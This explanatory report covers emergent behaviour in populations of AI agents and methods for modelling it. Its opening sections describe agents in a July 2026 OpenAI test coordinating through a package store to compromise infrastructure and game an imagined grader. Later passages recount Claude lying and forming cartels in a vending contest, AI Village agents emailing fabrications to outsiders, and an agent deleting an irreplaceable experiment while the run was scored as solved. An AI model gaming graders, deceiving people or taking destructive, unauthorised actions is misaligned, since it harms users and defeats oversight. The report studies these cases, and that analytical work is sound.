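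OpenAI later ran the closest thing to a controlled test, measuring how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products, so the context that people give a model can greatly affect this behaviour. The test does not establish how well that protection would hold under pressure from hundreds of peers.

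These explanations mostly form one causal chain. Impossible tasks gave the models a motive, their persistence kept them searching, the store put them in contact, and the group gave them more capability and sometimes permission, while people intervened late. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but unauthorised message boards had been appearing since May. Will Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across separate test runs.

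### What the investigators could not test

Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had no comparison run in which the same models worked on the same tasks without a channel between the agents. They judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but acknowledge that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some of these were. The agents did not achieve their overall aim during the period studied, so some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

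The end-of-run experiments are an exception because they required one agent to finish and another to receive the result. A lone agent could not have done them, however skilled, which makes them the clearest emergent behaviour in the incident.

Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, even though agents based on it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. In his AI-assisted essay *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao adds that words such as "sacrifice" and "civilization" can shape the story more than the evidence does. He also reports the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's objection that the environment was poorly secured, which makes the agents seem more capable. As Rao replies, an ordinary security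 failure can still lead to unusual organisation. The records are evidence of planning and some self-organisation, but do not show that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own.

The two main accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver, although it also discusses the imagined grader. In the independent analysis, about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour did so mainly to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% mainly to get solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for explaining the cooperation, because a way past the grader would have helped agents with hundreds of different tasks, while a solution to one task helps only the agents assigned to it.

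In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had also expected to find agents stealing answers. In her personal view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The investigation did not test this forecast of where such behaviour could lead.

### A shop run by agents

Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, was a much milder case. It put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers, suppliers and stock. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, one agent called Claudius ran the shop for about a month on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Some mistakes were its own, such as telling customers to pay into an account it had made up and failing to accept $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

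Claudius also lost money through its dealings with people. Customers talked it into discounts, and one employee's request for a tungsten cube started a run of orders for metal items, some of which it sold below cost. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

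For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash was introduced, but the agent approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic suspected this happened in spite of the chief executive. Anthropic gave more credit to the tools and to procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

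The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which had nothing to do with the shop. This is the project's clearest example of behaviour that arose between agents. The supervisor's leniency was probably not emergent, since a similar model had been just as generous on its own, and the second agent failed to correct the first.

Agents can behave differently when they compete. Will Anderson recounts that in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Claude Opus 4.8, so the market alone did not cause it.

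### The AI Village

The AI Village, a public project that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, gives agents from several companies a common goal, a group chat and computers with internet access. Visitors have at times been able to join the chat. In their first project, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in roughly a month. In another, they wrote a story and organised a reading in a San Francisco park. The agents had some human help on the day, and 23 people attended.

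While planning that event, the agents spent hours on a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Inventing a list is an ordinary error for a single language model, but interaction between the agents made it waste more time, because they read one another's references to the list and treated them as evidence that it was real. The false belief about the grader persisted in a similar way in July 2026.

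Gemini 2.5 Pro's difficulties in the Village were more clearly individual and could have happened without the other agents. It repeatedly clicked in the wrong place, blamed faults in the computer system and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI".

The Village also affected people who had not chosen to take part. Over two weeks in late 2025, its Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or fabrications. In December, an agent sent an unsolicited thank-you message to the programmer Rob Pike, who complained publicly. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Sage's staff could act within days because the agents worked in public and a recipient objected, whereas the message board at OpenAI had no outside readers.

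## Can a population's behaviour be predicted from measurements on one agent?

Investigators of the July 2026 incident could no longer query the research model behind most of the agents. When a model is still available, researchers can put one agent in the same described situation hundreds of times, which is rarely possible with people, and count how often it takes a given action. Repeating this for many situations gives the agent's response function. Researchers can then model a population without further calls to the language model, either by replacing each agent with a random draw from that function or by putting the function into a mean-field model, a set of equations for the average state of the population.

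For simple decisions, predictions from measurements on one agent have been accurate enough to locate a population's tipping points. They fail when the measurements leave out something in the context that affects what agents do.

### How a small majority grows

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first released in 2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied a choice with no right answer. Each agent supported one of two opinions with meaningless names, k and z. At each step a program picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt did not mention agreement, and agents had no memory of earlier steps. Most models slightly preferred one name, so the researchers kept swapping the names at random. Swapping did not work for "yes" and "no", because the preference for "yes" was too strong.

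Count one opinion as +1 and the other as −1, and let $m$ be the group's average. If 55 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.1. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At $\beta = 0$ they choose by coin toss, and at very high values they always join the larger side. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, as it sometimes went against small majorities.

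An agent that chooses +1 with probability $P$ and −1 otherwise has an expected opinion of $P - (1-P)$, which equals $\tanh(\beta m)$. The group's average therefore stops changing when

$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

For small $m$, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is approximately $\beta m$, so if all agents update together, each round multiplies a small majority by about $\beta$. Here $\beta$ plays the same role as the factor $g$ in the example of errors in a shared file. The table starts from a 55–45 split and leaves out random variation.

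| Rounds | Average opinion if $\beta = 0.5$ | Average opinion if $\beta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.853 |
| Final value | 0 | 0.859 |

When $\beta$ is below 1, the only solution is $m = 0$, and the group returns to an even split. At $\beta = 1.5$, an even split is still a solution, but any imbalance grows until about 93% of agents hold the opinion that started with the majority ($m = 0.86$ or $-0.86$). If the group starts evenly split, the theory predicts that it will take a side but not which one.

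Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others. They have applied such methods to opinions since the 1970s. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history.

### Why large groups may fail to agree

A majority of 93% is not unanimity. Even if everyone else agrees, an agent still chooses the other opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A nearly unanimous group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this number is below one only if

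$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. With $\beta = 1.5$, it corresponds to about 20 agents. Smaller groups soon reach full agreement by chance, but in much larger ones the expected time to do so grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the list of opinions grew. The critical group size is the size at which the falling $\beta$ meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

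De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only read a list and had no relationships to maintain. In Öz's report *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo says the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

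*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that the critical size reflects a limit of perception. Group size does not appear in $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, so a lasting majority can disappear in larger groups only if $\beta$ falls below 1. Itkin tested six models with De Marzo and colleagues' prompt. Agents reliably followed a 75–25 majority however long the list was, but some models followed slight majorities less reliably in longer lists. GPT-4o's $\beta$ stopped falling when the exact count of each opinion was added to its prompt.

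This is good evidence that the decline comes from how the model processes the list, though "perception" may be the wrong word for it. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, longer lists did not reduce its sensitivity to the majority. De Marzo and colleagues had also found no major decline in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority when asked to, but makes less use of it when asked which opinion it wants to support.

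The two papers also define the critical size differently. De Marzo and colleagues mean the largest group that can readily become unanimous, while Itkin means the largest that can sustain a majority. This is one reason his estimate for GPT-4o is about 900 and theirs is 80. The difference is greater for the DeepSeek model he tested, whose $\beta$ stayed near 1.9 at every size. About 97% of its agents would agree in a group of any size, so it has no critical size by Itkin's definition, whereas the formula for unanimity would give a limit of only about 45 agents.

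### A table of every possible memory

De Marzo and colleagues' agents could see everyone's opinion, but agents in the naming game know only the results of their own recent interactions. In this game, pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured the response function for the game by listing every memory an agent could have.

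Their agents chose between two words and remembered up to five interactions. Each interaction has four possible forms, because the agent and its partner can each say either word. The number of possible memories is therefore

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$$

For four models and eleven word pairs, the researchers read the probability of each word given each memory directly from the model's output scores and stored it in a table. A simulated agent only had to look up the probabilities for its current memory, and the simulations closely matched runs with the real models.

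For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. If $x_c$ is the share of agents with memory $c$, then

$$\frac{dx_c}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} T(a,b \to c)\, x_a x_b - x_c$$

The sum adds agents that have memory $c$ after an interaction. It multiplies the chance that an agent with memory $a$ meets one with memory $b$ by $T(a,b \to c)$, the probability that the first agent then has memory $c$. The last term subtracts agents with memory $c$ as they interact and update their memories.

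A made-up example with a much shorter memory shows how this can produce a bias. Suppose agents remember only the last word they heard, A or B, and choose evenly before their first interaction. After hearing A they say A 98% of the time, and after hearing B they say A 5% of the time. If $x$ is the share that last heard A, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.98x + 0.05(1-x) - x = 0.05 - 0.07x$$

The share settles at $0.05/0.07$, or about 71%. The agents begin with no preference, but they switch from B to A slightly more often than from A to B, and repeated interaction turns this difference into a clear majority. With the measured tables, populations usually reached consensus.

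Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and produced preferences where the agents had none. In populations of 24, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and interaction strengthened that preference. They had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". Individual agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet most populations settled on "gay". The four models had nearly identical initial tendencies for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

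Larger populations made the outcome more certain. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes, and 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% at the next three. In small populations, a few early choices can decide the result. If agents choose evenly at first, the share choosing one word typically varies by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. With less random variation, the small, consistent bias towards one word decides every run.

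The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in populations of six or more. Safety tests on a single agent or a group of one fixed size could therefore miss a bias that appears in a larger deployment.

The equation explains why, for most word pairs, one word always wins in large populations. Consensus on either word is a possible end state, but either only one is stable, or both are stable and agents with empty memories start on the side that leads to the favoured word. The equation also accounts for two exceptions, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", where large Llama populations never settled on one word. For both pairs, it has a mixed solution in which both words survive.

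De Marzo and colleagues found that agreement became harder as groups grew, while Flint and colleagues found that the outcome became more predictable. These findings are compatible because agents in De Marzo's experiment had a longer list to read when the group was larger, whereas agents in Flint's naming game never had to read more than five interactions.

### When the network matters

Most agents will not be able to interact with every other agent. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the tabulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, most with only a few neighbours. The tables should still apply, because an agent in the naming game sees its partner's word but not how many neighbours it has.

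For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, sparse networks reversed the winner. Some sparse networks also allowed Llama agents to agree on "old" or "young", which they could not do when every agent could meet every other. Reshuffling the neighbours before every interaction prevented this agreement, so it depended on repeated meetings between the same agents, which an equation for the average agent leaves out.

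An agent's position in the network also affects its influence. Passaro and colleagues added committed agents that always used the losing word. In the network where agents' numbers of neighbours varied most, the committed agents typically had to make up 3% of the population to overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they held the least-connected positions.

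In other situations, an agent sees and responds to the number of contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents deciding whether to share a political post. Each agent was the small model Mistral 7B with a prompt that described it as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. The prompt also contained the post, the number of the agent's contacts who supported it, and an instruction to answer yes or no.

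Baumann and Starnini measured $f(s,k)$, the probability that an agent shares a post when $s$ of its $k$ contacts have done so. They made 200 queries for each combination of $s$ and $k$, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 155, or about two million queries for each of four posts. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

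The number of sharers needed to make an agent likely to share depended on how many contacts it had. An agent with 20 contacts was more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18. Traditional models of social contagion usually assume that this threshold is either a fixed fraction of contacts or a fixed number of them, and neither assumption would have described these agents.

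### Predicting a cascade

An agent that declined to share a post decided again each time another contact shared it. To find the chance that it had shared by the time $s$ contacts had done so, Baumann and Starnini multiplied the probabilities that it declined each time and subtracted the result from 1:

$$F(s,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{s}\left[1 - f(j,k)\right]$$

For example, if an agent's chance of sharing is 10% after one contact shares, 20% after two and 40% after three, the chance that it has shared after all three is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or about 57%.

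They then calculated how far the post would spread. Let $\rho_0$ be the fraction of agents that share it at the start, known as the seeds, and let $q$ be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link eventually shares it. That agent is either a seed or one that its other contacts persuade:

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k A_k(q)$$

Here $w_k$ is the probability that the agent has $k$ contacts. $A_k(q)$, which comes from $F$, is the probability that the agent shares when each of its other $k-1$ contacts has shared with probability $q$. We can solve the equation by starting with $q = 0$, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new $q$ until it stops changing.

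The cascade stops at the lowest value of $q$ that satisfies the equation. On some networks, adding a few seeds removes the lowest solution, so the calculation continues to a much higher one. Past this tipping point, a post that would have reached only a small minority reaches most of the network.

Baumann and Starnini compared the predictions with simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched the cascades' sizes and tipping points. On networks with highly connected hubs, the tipping point ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% of agents, depending on the post.

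A response averaged over all numbers of contacts gave much worse predictions. On networks with hubs, it predicted that even a tiny number of seeds would start a large cascade. The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, however many agents had it, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but had 94% of the weight in the average. More sensible weightings did not remove the error. A response measured only on agents with 155 contacts, the nearest equivalent to a single large group, also failed.

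The averaged response could also predict too little spread. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged response predicted 45%. The averaged response therefore failed to predict a cascade on a sparse network, where many agents have only a few contacts. That cascade started with 1.6% of agents and reached about 73%.

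The success of the full measurement is unsurprising, as Baumann and Starnini say, because the agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the researchers had measured their response to all of these. The failure of the averaged measurements is more informative. The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted from the full measurement, which is odd because the measurements and simulations used the same prompts.

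### Societies on a laptop

Itkin tested the limits of such shortcuts by rebuilding published simulations with very simple agents. For each simulation, he collected a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, mostly from DeepSeek models, and fitted them with formulas of 2 to 12 parameters. The resulting simulations run on a laptop, and the model queries cost a few dollars in total. The table compares some of his results with the originals.

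| Original simulation | Published result | Result with simple agents |
|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, an economy of households | Correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and wage inflation | −0.67 with one DeepSeek model, −0.78 and −0.84 with related models |
| LLMTraveler, commuters choosing routes | Travel times mostly within 10% of equilibrium | 4.7% above equilibrium |
| Smallville, a town of 25 agents | 13 heard about a party and 5 attended | 11.4 heard about it and 4.5 attended, on average |
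| TwinMarket, investors trading shares | Frequent extreme price changes | Almost none at a moderate setting for how trades affect prices |
| AgentSociety, a city of over 10,000 agents | Polarised opinions | No polarisation if agents respond only to the population average |

The close matches are weaker evidence than they look. Itkin did not have Smallville's network of acquaintances, and his result depended on how many others each agent knew. About 7 agents heard about the party if each knew about four others, and about 19 did if each knew ten. The EconAgent result depended on the prompt as well as the model, since the correlation was only −0.43 when DeepSeek did not reason before deciding. The correlation also became stronger as Itkin added households. He therefore claims to have reproduced the mechanisms and general patterns, not the exact numbers.

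When all agents see the same number, such as an inflation rate, their individual variations average out as the population grows. When they see different signals, a prediction based on the average signal can be wrong however large the population is. Suppose an agent acts with probability $x^2$ after seeing a signal of strength $x$. If half the agents see 0.2 and half see 0.8, 34% of all agents act on average, but a model that gives everyone the average signal of 0.5 predicts 25%.

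Prediction fails for AgentSociety for this kind of reason, because its agents hear mainly from their neighbours and remember past conversations. Itkin's model produced polarisation once he tracked pairs of agents and gave them memories. In his model of TwinMarket, investors copied one another and followed trends, as in the original, but this led to extreme price changes only when he made trades affect prices more strongly. Measuring agents shows only how they respond to their environment, so researchers also have to measure how the environment, in this case the market, responds to them.

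Simple agents can also show when a published result does not depend on how agents behave. EconAgent reproduced Okun's law, an observed link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin replaced the households with agents that decided whether to work by tossing a coin and got −1.00. The link appears whatever the agents do, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working.

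### Emergent but predictable

The naming-game results show that emergent behaviour can be predictable. A GPT-4o agent with an empty memory has no preference between "White" and "African", yet a large population of such agents always chooses "African". A table of one agent's responses is enough to predict this, because it covers memories that the agent would acquire only by interacting with others, as well as the empty memory it starts with.

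This kind of emergence is weaker than Bedau's, which requires that the outcome can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. In large populations, an equation for the average can replace a simulation of every agent. Interaction still causes the behaviour, since agents that never met would keep choosing each option equally often. In small populations, researchers can usually predict only how often each outcome will occur.

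### Where measurement becomes impractical

The table grows very quickly with the number of words and the length of an agent's memory. With two words and a memory of ten interactions instead of five, there are about 1.4 million possible memories. With ten words, as in the original naming-game experiment, even a memory of five interactions allows about 10 billion. No one can list every context for an agent that reads long messages, takes notes and writes code.

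Researchers could measure some situations and estimate the rest, but Baumann and Starnini say it is unknown whether agents' responses are regular enough for this. A new model or a reworded prompt may require new measurements. Baumann and Starnini's results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Flint and colleagues' populations each consisted of copies of a single model. All these agents chose from a short list and did not have to solve a problem or plan ahead.

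Mixing models also makes prediction harder, because an agent's response may depend on which models it interacts with. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measured each pairing separately and found that some models strongly influenced others, while some pushed them towards the opposite answer.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied exchanges closer to ordinary conversation. They ran over 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents with different personas or expertise, which exchanged written messages about maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. Their equation resembles De Marzo and colleagues' formula, but it gives friendly and unfriendly contacts different weights and includes each agent's own leaning. They fitted it to changes of opinion inside the groups, not to queries of an isolated agent, so it can predict the behaviour of new groups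 only after someone has observed similar ones.

El and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where assuming that no agent changes its opinion between rounds would get 50%. On new questions, their equation scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead and 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone. In groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, it scored 80% to 82% for one round and 67% to 70% for all eight.

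Better measurements might not improve the longer predictions much. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and connections, and the runs often ended differently. Their equation was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for maths problems and 5 for political statements.

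## Which methods model a whole system?

A table of responses cannot cover agents like those in Carlini's compiler project, which took notes, planned ahead and changed code that other agents would read. Researchers instead run the whole system, reduce it to a few strategies or control links, or examine records of what it did.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
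| Agent-based simulation | The agents and a virtual environment | Many possible histories of the system | The real environment may differ |
| Empirical game theory | Average results of simulated encounters | Stable mixes of strategies | It covers only the strategies someone listed |
| Causal identification of agents | Runs in which actions have changed consequences | The parts of the system that adapt | It needs many runs, and the answer depends on where one draws boundaries |
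| Hazard analysis | A diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions and rules to prevent them | It gives no probabilities |
| Trace analysis | Logs, and ideally a way to rerun the system | The agent or step behind a failure | Some failures have no single cause |

### Agent-based simulation

In an agent-based simulation, agents act in a virtual environment over many steps while researchers record what happens. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, explains how to build one. The simulation needs an environment that responds to the agents' actions, channels between the agents, and controls such as access limits. The agents need the same models, prompts, tools and memory that they will have in use. The environment can be ordinary code or another language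 model that describes the consequences of each action.

Suppose a factory has one agent that forecasts demand and others that order materials, plan production and arrange transport. The forecasting agent misreads one figure in a sales report. Reid and colleagues propose planting such an error in a simulation, then measuring how much money the later agents waste because of it and how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to that figure. Testing the forecasting agent alone could show that it misreads numbers, but not how much money those errors waste.

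Researchers can also add agents, cut a channel or insert a faulty agent, then rerun the simulation. Abrahamsson and colleagues, for example, replaced a shared store with private ones. Differences between the runs are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers from either, because many flaws in the virtual environment affect both.

One run shows little, since the agents' behaviour varies by chance. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 100 runs still have a 37% chance of missing it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately provoking rare problems.

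To validate a simulation, researchers must check that it covers the situations agents will meet, measures what matters, and produces results that match events outside it. Counting messages that express agreement, for example, would be a poor measure of coordination. Extra detail doesn't guarantee a better match, since a detailed simulation may resemble companies in general but be hard to calibrate to a particular one.

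Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a simulated rate of 2% and a factor of 5, a company would plan for a failure rate of 10%. But the factor reflects someone's confidence in the simulation and is not a measurement. It also can't account for failures that never appeared in the simulation, because their simulated rate is zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

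Results apply to a particular prompt and model. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent, and they suggest rewording prompts without changing their intent to see whether a result holds. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, one missing clause nearly ended the use of the shared store. The naming game's tipping points varied widely between models, so a company that updates its model cannot assume that earlier simulation results still apply.

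### Payoff tables from simulated play

A simulation can produce thousands of long histories that are hard to compare. Empirical game-theoretic analysis condenses them into a table of average payoffs. Researchers choose a few strategies and simulate each pairing many times. A strategy can be a whole style of play, as in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), so an agent may remember and plan within each encounter. *Game of Phones* (2026), which studies contests between automated phone scammers and agents that bait them, explains that payoffs can't be determined without simulation because they depend on how a conversation develops.

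Here is an example with made-up numbers. Agents share a codebase, and some "grab" a file and edit it at once, while others "wait" until they have checked that nobody else is using it. Simulated pairs complete the following numbers of tasks per hour:

| | Partner grabs | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent grabs | 1 | 5 |
| Agent waits | 2 | 4 |

If a fraction $x$ of the population grabs, the average payoffs are

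$$f_{\text{grab}} = x + 5(1-x) = 5 - 4x, \qquad f_{\text{wait}} = 2x + 4(1-x) = 4 - 2x$$

The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, assumes that a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_{\text{grab}} - f_{\text{wait}}) = x(1-x)(1-2x)$$

When 20% of agents grab, they average 4.2 tasks an hour each and those that wait average 3.6, so grabbing spreads. When 80% grab, they average 1.8 and those that wait average 2.4, so grabbing declines. The population settles with half the agents grabbing, and every agent then averages 3 tasks an hour. If they all waited, each would average 4.

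Errors in the table can change the result. If two grabbing agents really completed 2.2 tasks each instead of 1, an agent would always complete more tasks by grabbing than by waiting, and waiting would die out. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tests for this sensitivity by estimating payoffs for three personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with and without communication, then counting how many of 2,000 resampled tables push the population in the same direction.

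*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same equation to study whether deceptive strategies would drive out cooperative ones. In one of its games, the Coin Game, one of the three types tended to take over from almost any starting mix. Among real agents, such a takeover requires someone to copy the successful type, for instance owners who adopt whichever configuration earns most. If owners choose agents for other reasons, the equation is of little use for predicting what will happen.

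A stable mix also poorly predicts what a particular model will do. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time cannot be exploited, but *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two studies in which language models favoured some options over others. *Game of Phones* therefore uses the equilibrium as a benchmark and measures how close the models come to it.

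The method also takes a lot of computation when more than two agents interact at once, because each combination of strategies would need its own simulations. Ten strategies make 55 different pairs but 92,378 different groups of ten.

### Which parts of a system are agents?

Both methods assume that the researcher already knows what the agents are, which can be unclear when several models, scripts and people contribute to one decision. Miehling and colleagues took their definition of an agent from Kenton and colleagues (2023), who offer a causal test of whether something would change its policy, the rule behind its decisions, if its actions had different consequences. Their causal models include ordinary variables, such as a decision and its result, and further variables for the mechanisms that determine them. A researcher changes the mechanism that links the action to its result and checks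 whether the policy changes too.

Suppose a system sends computing jobs to server A because it is faster than server B. The researcher makes B faster and lets the system detect the change. A script that always chooses A will not adapt. In a team where a manager agent picks the server and a worker agent carries out the choice, the manager switches to B, while the worker's rule is still to follow the manager's orders. For this decision, the test identifies the manager as the agent, even if both run on the same model.

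The researcher has to decide what counts as the policy. For a language model, the policy has to be the rule the model follows for this task, not the fixed weights. That rule changes once the model's context includes the servers' new speeds.

One can also treat the whole team as a single system and repeat the test, to check Miehling and colleagues' claim that a system can have more agency than its components. But this would take many runs. For an expensive project like Carlini's, one would have to repeat all the work with changed consequences, several times to average out chance. Kenton and colleagues worked with small models of a few variables.

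### Listing unsafe control actions

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, before a system is built or run. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken components. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they identify unsafe control actions, work out why those might occur, and write rules to prevent them.

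*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved.

Consider a similar system with a researcher, an agent and a file tool. The loss to prevent is that of irreplaceable data, and the hazard is deleting a folder that has no copy. The researcher gives instructions and approvals and receives summaries. The agent sends the tool commands to copy or delete, and receives file listings and error messages. STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

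| Type | Unsafe action | How it could happen | Rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not ask before deleting | Its instructions mention only the build | The tool requires approval for deletions |
| Given when unsafe | The researcher approves deleting the only copy | The request states the folder's size but not whether a copy exists | Every request lists existing copies |
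| Too early or too late | The researcher says "stop" after the deletion | Deleting takes less than a second | The tool keeps deleted files for a week |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent interrupts a backup, then deletes the original | The tool reports only that the backup has started | The tool compares the copy with the original first |

The outcome in the second row can occur without any malfunction. The tool reports the size correctly, the agent passes it on, and the researcher gives a reasonable answer to an incomplete question.

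*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help people carry out STPA. It treats the model, the automatic checks and the on-call engineer as controllers, and finds hazards such as a report going out with unresolved validation errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a much larger problem, the loss of human control over AI, and converts each hazard into a state the system must never enter.

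Such lists help designers, but STPA assumes the worst case and does not estimate how often anything will go wrong. It can also miss a channel that analysts leave out of their diagram. For example, if analysts of OpenAI's ExploitGym test had drawn the package store only as a source of software, their diagram would have shown no link between the agents.

Scenario analysis has the same limitation on a larger scale. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) combines findings from earlier research with descriptions of two domains, and diagrams the resulting interactions in a graphical notation called Agentology. One domain is an electricity grid with agents at every level, from single households to cross-border trade (Help Net Security, *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*). Trading agents could herd and make prices swing, or tacitly collude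 to keep them high. The other domain is social welfare, where separate assessments by different agents could accumulate into a lasting score that affects people's access to services, even if nobody decided to create a scoring system.

Researchers have observed herding and tacit collusion in experiments, so the grid scenario is plausible, but the scenario contains no measurements from a grid. It is most useful as a list of things to simulate, such as whether thousands of household agents that receive the same price signal all start charging batteries at once.

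### Recording and replaying a run

After a failure, investigators need a record of what crossed each interface. IBM researchers have proposed a theoretical model with "observability layers", which monitor exchanges between agents and between agents and their environment. They suggest starting with systems in which each agent triggers at most one other, so that activity does not branch. This makes causes easier to trace, but it excludes systems in which a lead agent assigns work to several others and systems that use message boards. A full record would also have to cover the human–agent interface, because a reworded instruction can change everything that follows.

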